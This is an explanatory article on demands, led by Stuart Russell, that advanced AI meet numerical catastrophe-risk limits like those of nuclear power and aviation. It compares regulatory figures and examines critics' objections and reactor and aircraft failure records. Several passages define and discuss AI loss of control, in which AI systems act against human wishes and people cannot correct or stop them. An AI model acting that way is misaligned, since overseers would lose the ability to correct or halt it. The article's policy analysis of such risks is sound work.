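# The demand that AI meet numerical catastrophe-risk limits like those of nuclear power and aviation

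## What a numerical safety target is

A numerical safety target is a stated limit on how often a technology may cause a given harm. Aviation and nuclear regulators in the United States adopted such targets in the 1980s, and makers of aircraft and reactors now calculate the probability of serious failures as part of getting a design approved. Some AI researchers, above all Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, propose that developers of advanced AI be required to show that the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe is below a stated figure. Catastrophe in this debate means mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. The same researchers argue that training and testing, the methods developers now rely on, cannot produce such a figure.

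### The parts of a target

Besides a figure such as "one in a billion", a numerical safety target specifies the harm it limits, the unit of exposure it applies to, and the evidence a regulator will accept as meeting it.

Regulators define the harm carefully, and often more narrowly than an outsider would expect. The best-known figure in the field is the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) target of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour for "catastrophic" failure conditions. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on showing that an airliner's onboard systems are safe, defines a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Nuclear regulators often count core damage, an accident that seriously damages a reactor's fuel but need not kill anyone.

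Changing the definition of an accident can change a safety target even if the number stays the same. The official history in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* gives an example. In 1973 the staff of the NRC's predecessor suggested that serious reactor accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, defining a serious accident as one that gave people a radiation dose above the limits in the siting rules. Three years later the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed the same one-in-a-million figure for an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The later proposal was looser because it allowed a worse accident at the same frequency.

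The definition must also specify which causes count. The FAA does not count sabotage among external events, and it does not require probabilities for crew or maintenance error because it does not consider such figures feasible. Some emergency evacuation equipment is also exempt from the probability rule. Too many different things can lead to an evacuation to calculate its probability, so the agency requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats security similarly, judging it qualitatively. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) argues that an "intelligent adversary" plans and acts deliberately, which does not lend itself to numerical estimation.

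Exposure accumulates as people use the technology, and is measured in units such as flight hours, years of reactor operation, or years a person lives near a plant. The **failure rate** is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. For aircraft, the FAA defines it as the number of times a failure condition is predicted to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft are expected to fly. In practice, engineers divide the probability of the failure on a typical flight by the average flight length. A failure with a four-in-a-billion chance of occurring on a four-hour flight thus has a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

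A rate and a probability are nearly the same number when both are small, but they diverge over long exposures. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one failure during an exposure t is 1 − e^(−λt). For 100 reactors that each run for 40 years at a core damage rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the expected number of core damage accidents is 100 × 40 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.4, and the probability of at least one is about 33%.

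Regulators rarely use a single number. The FAA permits lower probabilities for more harmful failures: on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for "major" failure conditions, 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" ones and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) uses pairs of levels. A risk above the "basic safety level" is unacceptable, and a risk below the "regulatory focus level" is broadly acceptable, so inspectors stop pressing for improvements. Risks between the two are tolerable, by which ONR means that society will live with them for the sake of some benefit as long as somebody keeps them under control. British law requires operators to keep reducing risk at every level until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds, so ONR warns its inspectors against treating the lower figure as a goal.

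A numerical target also comes with requirements for evidence, which popular accounts tend to leave out. The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, because the analysis is uncertain. An applicant must also show that no single failure can cause the catastrophe, and must deal with latent failures, which go unnoticed when they occur. The FAA may treat a result within a factor of three of 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. In Britain, a nuclear operator submits a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a plant is safe at each stage of its life, and inspectors use the risk figures as one aid in judging it.

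### Targets that regulators use

The NRC's safety goals are unusual because they limit nuclear risk to a fraction of other risks. Its 1986 policy statement includes two quantitative objectives for people living near a plant. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of prompt death from other accidents, and plant operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. The limits therefore change with the background risk. If other accidents killed 5 in every 10,000 people a year, the first limit would be 5 in 10 million.

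The 1986 statement set no number for core damage, as the NRC (1997) later noted. In 1980, the advisory committee had proposed a goal of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for large-scale fuel melting, and it had the same value in mind when it recommended in 1998 that core damage frequency become a fundamental goal, according to the NRC (2000).

| Regulator | Harm | Unit of exposure | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
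| FAA | One failure condition that would kill two or more people | Flight hour, averaged over all aircraft of a type | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |
| NRC | Prompt death from a reactor accident | Average individual near a plant | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents |
| NRC | Cancer death from plant operation | Population near a plant | 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes |
| NRC | Core damage | Reactor-year | 10⁻⁴ |
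| ONR | Death of a member of the public | One person, one year | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁴; broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ |
| ONR | Death of a worker | One person, one year | Unacceptable above 10⁻³; broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ |
| ONR | Accidents that kill 100 or more people, at once or eventually | One site, one year | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁵; broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁷ |

ONR's 2026 text is a draft that would replace its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020). ONR took comments until 18 September and expects to publish the final version in December, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The levels for individual deaths in both editions come from a framework that Britain's Health and Safety Executive published in 2001.

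None of the figures in the table is itself a legal limit. American law requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", and the FAA offers 10⁻⁹ as guidance on what that means. The NRC's safety goals are policy, not regulation. ONR's binding limits apply to radiation doses. Its figures for the probability of death are guidance for inspectors, though a plant that exceeds the upper level can expect close attention and possibly an order to shut down.

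### Why the units matter

Measured per hour, the reactor limit is roughly eleven times the aircraft limit of 10⁻⁹. A year has 8,760 hours, so the reactor limit of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation. Most of the apparent 100,000-fold difference between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹ therefore comes from the units. The limits also cover different harms, since the aircraft limit applies to events that are fatal by definition and the reactor limit includes events that may kill no one.

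The size of the fleet matters as much. Suppose that the world's airliners fly 100 million hours a year, a round number chosen to keep the sum simple. A failure condition that sits exactly at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would then occur

10⁻⁹ per hour × 10⁸ hours per year = 0.1 times a year,

or once a decade somewhere in the world. That is for one failure condition, and an airliner has many. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure as a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together, shared among an assumed 100 conditions. With every condition at its ceiling, the same fleet would suffer ten such accidents a year. This is what the limit would permit on those assumptions, not a forecast of what happens.

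Specialists also make mistakes with units. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the British levels for risk of death as 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ "per plant-year", whereas ONR states them per person per year. The difference is large. On average, a yearly risk of 10⁻⁴ per person would cause one death a year among 10,000 people, while a plant with a 10⁻⁴ chance per year of a fatal accident would have one such accident in 10,000 years.

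It is still undecided whether a yearly limit for AI would apply to each system, each developer or the whole world. If each developer had the same small limit and twenty developers reached it, the total risk would be close to twenty times that limit.

### Estimate, bound and guarantee

Two people can quote the same probability and mean quite different things. A commuter, for example, might have to reach the office within 30 minutes and have been late on 2 of the last 100 mornings.

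Her best guess at the chance of being late tomorrow is 2%. That is an **estimate**, and the true probability may well be higher. She can also use the same record to calculate, with 95% confidence, that the true probability is no more than about 6%. That is a **bound**, a ceiling that comes with a stated confidence or stated assumptions. Her bound assumes that the mornings are independent of one another and that tomorrow resembles the rest. A bound from a small sample is well above the estimate, and it falls only as she records more mornings.

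She could also reason without any record of past mornings. The route is 12 kilometres long, so if the car never travels at less than 30 kilometres an hour, the drive takes at most 24 minutes and she cannot be late. This is a **guarantee**, a bound proved from stated assumptions. The arithmetic is correct, but if a lorry blocks the road, the assumption fails and she can no longer conclude anything from the proof about when she will arrive.

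Regulators mostly compare reactor and aircraft targets with estimates of risk rather than bounds on it. ONR asks for risks on a "realistic or best estimate basis", because its target levels derive from actual industrial data, and it allows reasonably conservative assumptions where a best estimate is not practicable. The FAA's rate per flight hour is also a prediction, though an applicant has to justify the assumptions and data behind it. ONR is stricter about large or early releases of radioactive material. The operator should show either that the sequence of events leading to such a release is physically impossible, which is close to a guarantee, or that it is extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence", which is closer to a bound.

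### Empirical alignment and provable safety

The dispute over AI targets is about which of these claims each method of making AI safe can support. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes alignment as the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, even under worst-case and adversarial conditions. Developers now approach this problem through empirical alignment. They train a model on large amounts of data and then train it further to favour the behaviour they want, often with people or other models grading its answers. They check the result by running tests, hiring people to provoke bad behaviour, inspecting the model's internal workings and monitoring it in use. They do not write the resulting behaviour down as a set of rules or prove that the model will keep to it.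 Their evidence is about how the model behaved in the cases they examined.

Developers seldom turn this evidence into a probability of harm. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which a developer must add particular safeguards. Capability stands in for risk, and the threshold typically includes no unit of exposure or failure rate.

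Provable approaches try to obtain a guarantee of safety. The best-developed family of proposals, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks by proof that an action or a whole system meets the specification according to the world model, possibly with a small stated probability of failure. The system may take an action only if it passes this check. The proof applies to the real world only if the world model is accurate enough, and it protects people only from the harms that the specification covers.

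## The argument that AI should meet such a target

Russell's public statements since late 2025, taken together, amount to an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. Society limits the probability of serious reactor and aircraft accidents by number.
2. Advanced AI could do far greater harm than a reactor accident or an air crash.
3. The worse the harm, the lower the probability that society should accept, so the limit for AI should be at least as strict as the limits for reactors and aircraft.
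4. The developer has to show that a system meets the limit. Nobody else has to show that it is dangerous.
5. Empirical alignment cannot show that a system meets the limit.

Therefore developers should not release such systems until some other method can show that the systems meet the target. On a stronger version of the argument, developers should not build them either.

Premises 1, 2 and 5 are claims of fact. Premises 3 and 4 are judgements about how much risk people may impose on others and who has to prove what, so experiments on AI systems cannot settle them.

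### Who asks for what

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, released the winter edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on their safety practices. The announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), quoted Russell as asking for "proof" that companies can cut the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". Companies instead admit to risks of one in ten, one in five or even one in three, he wrote, and "can neither justify nor improve those numbers". Russell is asking for a bound or a guarantee, whereas the companies' figures are estimates. Shortform's summary of a podcast interview from the same week gives the same limit.

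Russell argued at a conference in Munich that a developer should have to demonstrate before deployment that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold, according to The New World's *Germansplaining*. In New Delhi in February 2026, he asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", NDTV reported. Such limits would give AI a graded scale like the FAA's.

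According to Mint (2026), he also said in New Delhi that making systems capable first and adding safety later "absolutely doesn't work", and he called training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe". These claims go further than premise 5, which is only that the evidence of safety falls short. A system could be safe even if nobody can show that it is.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, asked for less in 2025. He and three of his students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", which News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* describes as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first atomic bomb test after calculating the odds of a runaway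 fusion reaction. According to PC Gamer, Tegmark's own calculations put the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90%. He wants several companies to agree on one method so that the results create political pressure. His request sets no limit, so a company that published a calculated risk of 30% would have done the calculation he asked for, even though that risk is far above Russell's limit.

Premise 5 has its broadest support in the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from yearly meetings of researchers from universities, governments and AI companies. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) says that techniques for bounding risk could provide assurances like those of existing standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but that current models and methods do not allow strong assurances of this kind about the most advanced AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore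 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) repeats both points but refers to bounds on "the likelihood of certain behaviors" instead of bounds on risk. This is a smaller goal, because a regulator who knows how often a model misbehaves still does not know how likely a catastrophe is to follow.

The 2026 edition is more direct about testing. The worst behaviour that testers find sets only a lower limit on the worst harm a model could do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate that harm. Bengio and colleagues conclude that established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of worst-case risk. Their contributors included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all in a personal capacity. Premise 5 is therefore not a fringe opinion, at least as a claim about today's methods.

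The Consensus gives weaker support to the rest of the argument. Russell and Tegmark sat on the committee that drafted the 2025 edition, which already contained the comparison with jet engines and reactors, and on the steering committee that commented on the 2026 edition. Others therefore did not reach the comparison independently. Both editions cover research rather than policy, and they discuss quantitative bounds as a research goal, not a condition for release.

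Company rules also lack the numbers that Russell wants. The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that the safety frameworks of five leading companies "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". The reviewers advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. A measurable threshold can still fall short of Russell's demand, since a company could define it as a test score without stating a probability of catastrophe. Russell was one of the seven reviewers, so the Index is not independent support for his argument.

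Russell has applied the limit at different stages. In Munich he spoke of deployment. In a *Guardian* column of June 2026, which AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026) summarises, he called for licences with minimum safety standards before companies build and release frontier systems. Bengio and colleagues note that developers first use their most capable models internally, without external oversight. A rule that applied only at release would not cover that internal use.

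### Where the reactor figure comes from

Russell has given different figures on different occasions. In a December 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he started from one in ten million a year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. In Munich, according to The New World, he gave the figure as one in a million.

| Occasion | Limit for a reactor, per year | Limit for AI | AI risk cited | Gap claimed |
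|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | No figure | Loss of control: 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 10 to 1 in 3 | None |
| Interview, December 2025 | Meltdown: 1 in 10 million | Extinction: 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 10% to 25% | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| Munich | Meltdown: 1 in a million | Extinction: 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 | 10 million times |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Plant failure: 1 in 10 million | No figure | 10% to 70% | 10 to 50 million times |

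Mint describes the one-in-ten-million limit as a requirement for nuclear plants in Europe, but neither Mint nor The New World names a regulator. Both figures are much too low to be the usual limit on core damage (roughly, a meltdown). The NRC's figure is 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand, per reactor-year.

Russell's numbers look more like limits on accidents that harm the public. One in ten million is the lower of the two levels that Britain's ONR uses for accidents that kill 100 or more people. In 1973, the staff of the NRC's predecessor suggested one in a million for accidents that exposed people to radiation above the siting limits. These matches do not prove where he got his numbers. If he meant the British level, "required" is too strong, because a plant can exceed ONR's lower level and still count as tolerable.

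One in a hundred million is not a reactor requirement either. It is 10,000 times stricter than the NRC's core damage figure and ten times stricter than ONR's lower level for accidents with 100 deaths. In the interview, Russell started from one in ten million for a meltdown and made it 10 to 100 times stricter because extinction is worse. This applies premise 3, but how much stricter the limit should be is a judgement. The phrase "in line with nuclear reactor requirements" fairly describes his reasoning but not the figure itself.

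### How large the gap is

Russell's claim in New Delhi that AI is 10 million to 50 million times over the risk limit works only if the limit is one in a hundred million, the other limit he has used. A 10% risk is 10 million times that limit, and a 50% risk is 50 million times. Mint reported the claim alongside a reactor limit of one in ten million. With that limit, 10 million times over would mean that catastrophe was certain, and 50 million times over would mean a probability of 500%.

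Even then, the calculation divides a total probability by a yearly one. When a company leader says there is a 25% chance of catastrophe, the figure covers the whole period in which it might happen. To compare it with a yearly limit, one has to choose a period and spread the risk over it. If the total probability is P, the period is T years and the risk is the same each year, the yearly probability is

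r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

A 25% risk over 20 years is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 1 − 0.75^(1/20), or about 1.4%. That is 1.4 million times Russell's limit. Dividing the full 25% by the limit, without first converting it to an annual risk, gives 25 million.

Twenty years is only an assumption, and the estimates Russell cites don't specify a period. The next table shows by what factor each total exceeds a limit of one in a hundred million a year.

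| Total probability | Spread over 5 years | Over 20 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 million | 530,000 | 110,000 |
| 25% | 5.6 million | 1.4 million | 290,000 |
| 70% | 21 million | 5.8 million | 1.2 million |

Russell's lowest claim, that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, is about right if a 10% risk is spread evenly over a century and compared with his two limits for extinction. His higher claims are defensible only if nearly all the danger falls within a single year, such as the year someone first switches on a system far more capable than people.

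The comparison has another mismatch of units, because a reactor limit applies to one plant or site, while the estimates for AI cover the whole industry. If 400 reactors each had a one-in-ten-million chance of a serious accident a year, the chance of one somewhere would be about one in 25,000 a year.

The argument still holds after these corrections because the gap is so large. Regulators would be very generous if they allowed the entire AI industry a yearly extinction risk of 10⁻⁴, the NRC's figure for damage to a single reactor's fuel. A 10% risk spread over a century would still exceed that limit about tenfold, and a 25% risk over 20 years would exceed it about 140-fold. If the company leaders' estimates are right, AI fails every limit in this range. The exact multiple is not very meaningful, and "10 to 50 million" should not be quoted as a measurement.

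Those estimates are weak evidence on their own. The 60 to 70% comes from engineers Russell did not name. According to the interview, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the 25% as a probability of "catastrophic harm to humanity". In New Delhi, Russell spoke of a 25% chance that the technology would kill everyone on Earth. That is a narrower and worse outcome, so if he had Amodei's figure in mind, he overstated it.

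The demand for proof does not depend on the estimates, however, because even a developer who is certain that there is no danger would have to show it. A limit of one in a hundred million a year allows a total risk of about one in five million over 20 years. A sceptic who estimated the risk over that period at one in a thousand would still be 5,000 times above the limit.

### Which premise each critic rejects

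Critics who think the nuclear and aviation comparison is misleading reject premise 1. Regulators put numbers on only some risks, and both the FAA and ONR leave deliberate attacks out of their calculations. An AI system working against its overseers, or a person misusing one, is more like a deliberate attack than a mechanical failure. On this view, nuclear and aviation regulation provides no precedent for putting a number on the main danger from AI.

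Others doubt that AI will cause such harm soon. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who spoke on the same panel as Russell in New Delhi, told Mint that the risks are serious but that she does not expect catastrophe within five years. Song and colleagues reported that some experts consider loss of control in the next several years implausible, while others consider it likely. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that current capabilities were still insufficient for loss of control, although evidence for the relevant capabilities was growing. A critic with these doubts rejects premise 2 for present systems but may accept it for later ones.

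Premise 3 makes the limit depend on the harm alone. Critics who would also weigh the benefits can cite Russell himself, who said in Munich that people accept a small risk of meltdown partly because the benefit of nuclear power is clear. By the same reasoning, large enough benefits from AI might justify a looser limit.

Critics raise two objections to the burden of proof in premise 4. Some would restrict a technology only after evidence of harm has appeared. Song and colleagues describe the dilemma behind this position, in which early measures may be unnecessary or ineffective but waiting may leave society unprepared. Other critics say that nobody can calculate a meaningful probability for an event that has never happened, so a developer who produced one would have shown nothing.

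Researchers who work on empirical alignment mostly dispute premise 5. They argue that tests, monitoring and restrictions on what a system can do may together support an adequate safety case, even if no single test can bound the risk.

A critic can also accept all five premises and still resist the conclusion. Fortune (2026) reported that Russell himself believes the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. A critic can reply that a limit that only some developers obey would hand the technology to the rest. A critic can also object that a limit nobody can meet is a ban, and that its supporters should defend it as one.

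## How reactor and aircraft figures are produced, and how well they have held

Russell assumes that reactor and aircraft makers can show how rarely their products will fail. They do this mostly by calculation, because nobody can fly a new airliner for a billion hours before selling it. The calculations use the records of earlier machines and individual parts, and leave out some causes of accidents, including software errors. Later accidents provide a partial check on the results.

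### Where one in a billion comes from

The aircraft figure goes back to Concorde. As the FAA recounts, the British Civil Aviation Authority in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It estimated roughly that 10% of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved onerous, so the authority shared it equally among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions:

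10⁻⁶ per hour × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The accident rate was a historical average, the 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 was an assumption that made the work manageable. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes a second derivation. Suppose a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, and each with 10 systems that have 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions per system. The fleet flies a total of about 10⁷ hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, any one condition has a 1% chance of occurring in that time, which fits the official meaning of "extremely improbable", a failure that nobody expects during the life of the type. Together, the 100 conditions would still cause one catastrophe on average. Rushby adds that manufacturers now build some types in the thousands,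 and that airlines fly them harder and for longer than in this example.

The FAA has nevertheless kept the figure at 10⁻⁹ because airliners designed under it, and under the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, have been acceptably safe in service. The agency says the figure is not a goal for the accident rate. A calculation that meets it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

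### Fault trees and event trees

To check a design against the target, engineers often use a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes:

1. They choose the failure to analyse, such as the loss of all hydraulic power.
2. They list its immediate causes and connect them by logic. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur.
3. They break down each cause in the same way until they reach basic events, such as a stuck valve, for which they have failure data.
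4. They find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that would produce the failure.
5. They multiply the probabilities within each cut set, assuming that the events are independent, and add up the results.

The FAA works through a fault tree with seven cut sets for a flight of 2.5 hours. One cut set has two parts. The first fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so it has a 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of failing during the flight. The second fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can stay broken for 1,000 hours without anyone noticing, so the chance that it has already failed is about 4 × 10⁻³. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the chance that both parts fail, about 10⁻⁹ per flight.

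The seven cut sets add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is within the target. The design still fails because it breaks two other FAA limits. The chance that a hidden failure is already present can be at most one in a thousand, and the rate at which one further failure would then cause the catastrophe can be at most about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

Reactor analysts combine event trees, which trace what can follow from a starting event, with fault trees, which supply the probability at each branch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, emergency cooling then fails to start one time in 100, and the containment building leaks one time in 10. The break then leads to core damage at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and to a release of radioactive material at a rate of 10⁻⁶.

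Analysts repeat this for every starting event they can identify, from broken pipes to earthquakes, and add up the probabilities of the sequences that end in core damage. The total leaves out any accident they did not think of. This method is called **probabilistic risk assessment**, and it calculates the probability of an accident from a model of how component failures, human errors and outside events combine.

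### When backups fail together

The multiplication inside a cut set works only if the failures are independent. Take two redundant channels, either of which can do the job alone, and suppose that each fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a common cause, such as a fire or a power cut that disables both. The rate at which both fail becomes

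0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is 500 times higher.

Nearly all of that comes from the common cause, so a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help. To reach 10⁻⁹ with any number of these channels, a designer would have to show that fewer than one failure in 100,000 has a common cause.

On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over Indonesia and lost all four engines, but the crew restarted them and landed. John Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) opens with a flight on that date. Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, argues that regulators' reasoning about redundancy leads to imperfect predictions of how well it works in practice.

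The FAA accepts that independence between failures "may not exist in the practical sense" and asks applicants to look for shared causes. They examine equipment installed close together, outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several parts at once.

### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

Software does not wear out, but a program with an error fails whenever it meets the triggering conditions, and identical copies in redundant channels fail together. In its 1988 guidance, the FAA wrote that it was "not feasible" to assess the number or kinds of errors left in software after development and testing. The 2024 edition adds that exhaustive testing of complex functions may be impossible because engineers cannot determine every state the system might be in.

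Regulators therefore look at how developers work. The industry standard DO-178C sorts software into five levels according to the worst failure it could contribute to, from Level A for catastrophic failures to Level E for failures with no effect on safety. Levels A to D each have a list of objectives, and Level E has none. For example, developers have to trace requirements through to the code and test the code against those requirements. At the higher levels, people outside the development team must do some of the checking. The standard sets no failure rate for the program.

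A catastrophic failure has to be a hundred times rarer than a hazardous one, yet Level A has 71 objectives and Level B has 69, by the count in Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*. Rushby calls this a conundrum, since two more objectives do not obviously make software a hundred times more reliable. One answer, which he credits to Bev Littlewood and others, is that developers are really claiming that the program has no errors. A program without errors never fails, and each extra check makes it more likely that the program has none.

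Holloway, a NASA researcher, found that DO-178C mostly gives no reasons for its objectives. He had to infer its central assumption that software is safe if it correctly meets its requirements. This assumption holds only if other engineers have already identified the hazards and written the right requirements. The approach had a very good record when Rushby wrote in 2011, since nobody had blamed a crash in passenger service on a software error.

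### Reactors against their predictions

The first large probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power was the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of 1975. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the three-year, $3 million study with Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), some officials at the commission wanted to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, although no such accident had yet happened. Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

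Critics attacked the calculations, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings. The NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes the reviewers' complaint about "the invention and use of wrong statistical methods". The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure that the study had understated its uncertainty. The estimate might have been sound, but nobody could use the study's error range as a bound.

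In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study's results on behalf of EPRI, the American power companies' research institute, arguing that they were probably too high, and at most a factor of four too low.

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and operators misread the leak and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and interest in its methods revived after the accident.

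The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents at large commercial plants have melted a substantial part of a core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, one and a half times the NRC's figure of 10⁻⁴ and three times Rasmussen's estimate. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Including partial melting at early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the rate further.

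Three accidents are a small sample. If the true rate had been 10⁻⁴, the chance of three or more by now would have been about 32%. At Rasmussen's estimate, it would have been about 8%. The comparison is also imprecise, because his team studied two American plants and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the NRC never licensed. The record suggests that Rasmussen's estimate was too low by a small factor, but the record is far too short to test a limit of one in a hundred million.

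Fukushima was also a common-cause failure. The reactors had backup generators, and one tsunami flooded nearly all of them.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised nuclear safety regulation, argues that plant risk studies make three assumptions that each set the calculated risk too low. The studies treat ageing as harmless, although ageing materials have killed four workers. They treat reactor vessels as unbreakable, although embrittlement forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to shut. They also assume that workers make fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

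### The Space Shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Space Shuttle's record is a sharper test because estimates of its risk differed by a factor of a thousand. Richard Feynman reported them in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, and working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many missions would have been about one in a million at the managers' figure and 39% at the engineers' figure.

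The managers had not derived their number from failure data. A range safety officer who studied the data found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

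Engineers also disagreed with one another about how likely the main engines were to fail. The manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300.

Feynman also found that officials had taken warnings as reassurance. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal to a third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a seal failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. The designers had never meant the seals to erode, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so a safe return was little evidence that the next flight would be safe.

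Boeing's mistake on the 737 MAX was to underrate a hazard, a judgement that came before any calculation. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each of two aircraft activated MCAS, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

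That classification determined how strict the rest of the assessment would be. The limit for a major failure condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, 10,000 times looser than the limit for a catastrophic one, and a single failure is allowed to cause it. If Boeing had classified the activation as catastrophic, it could not have let the software rely on one sensor.

MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so the crashes do not strictly contradict the claim that software errors had caused no passenger deaths. But the assumption that Holloway identified, that the requirements are correct, was false in this case, and software that meets wrong requirements can still crash an aircraft.

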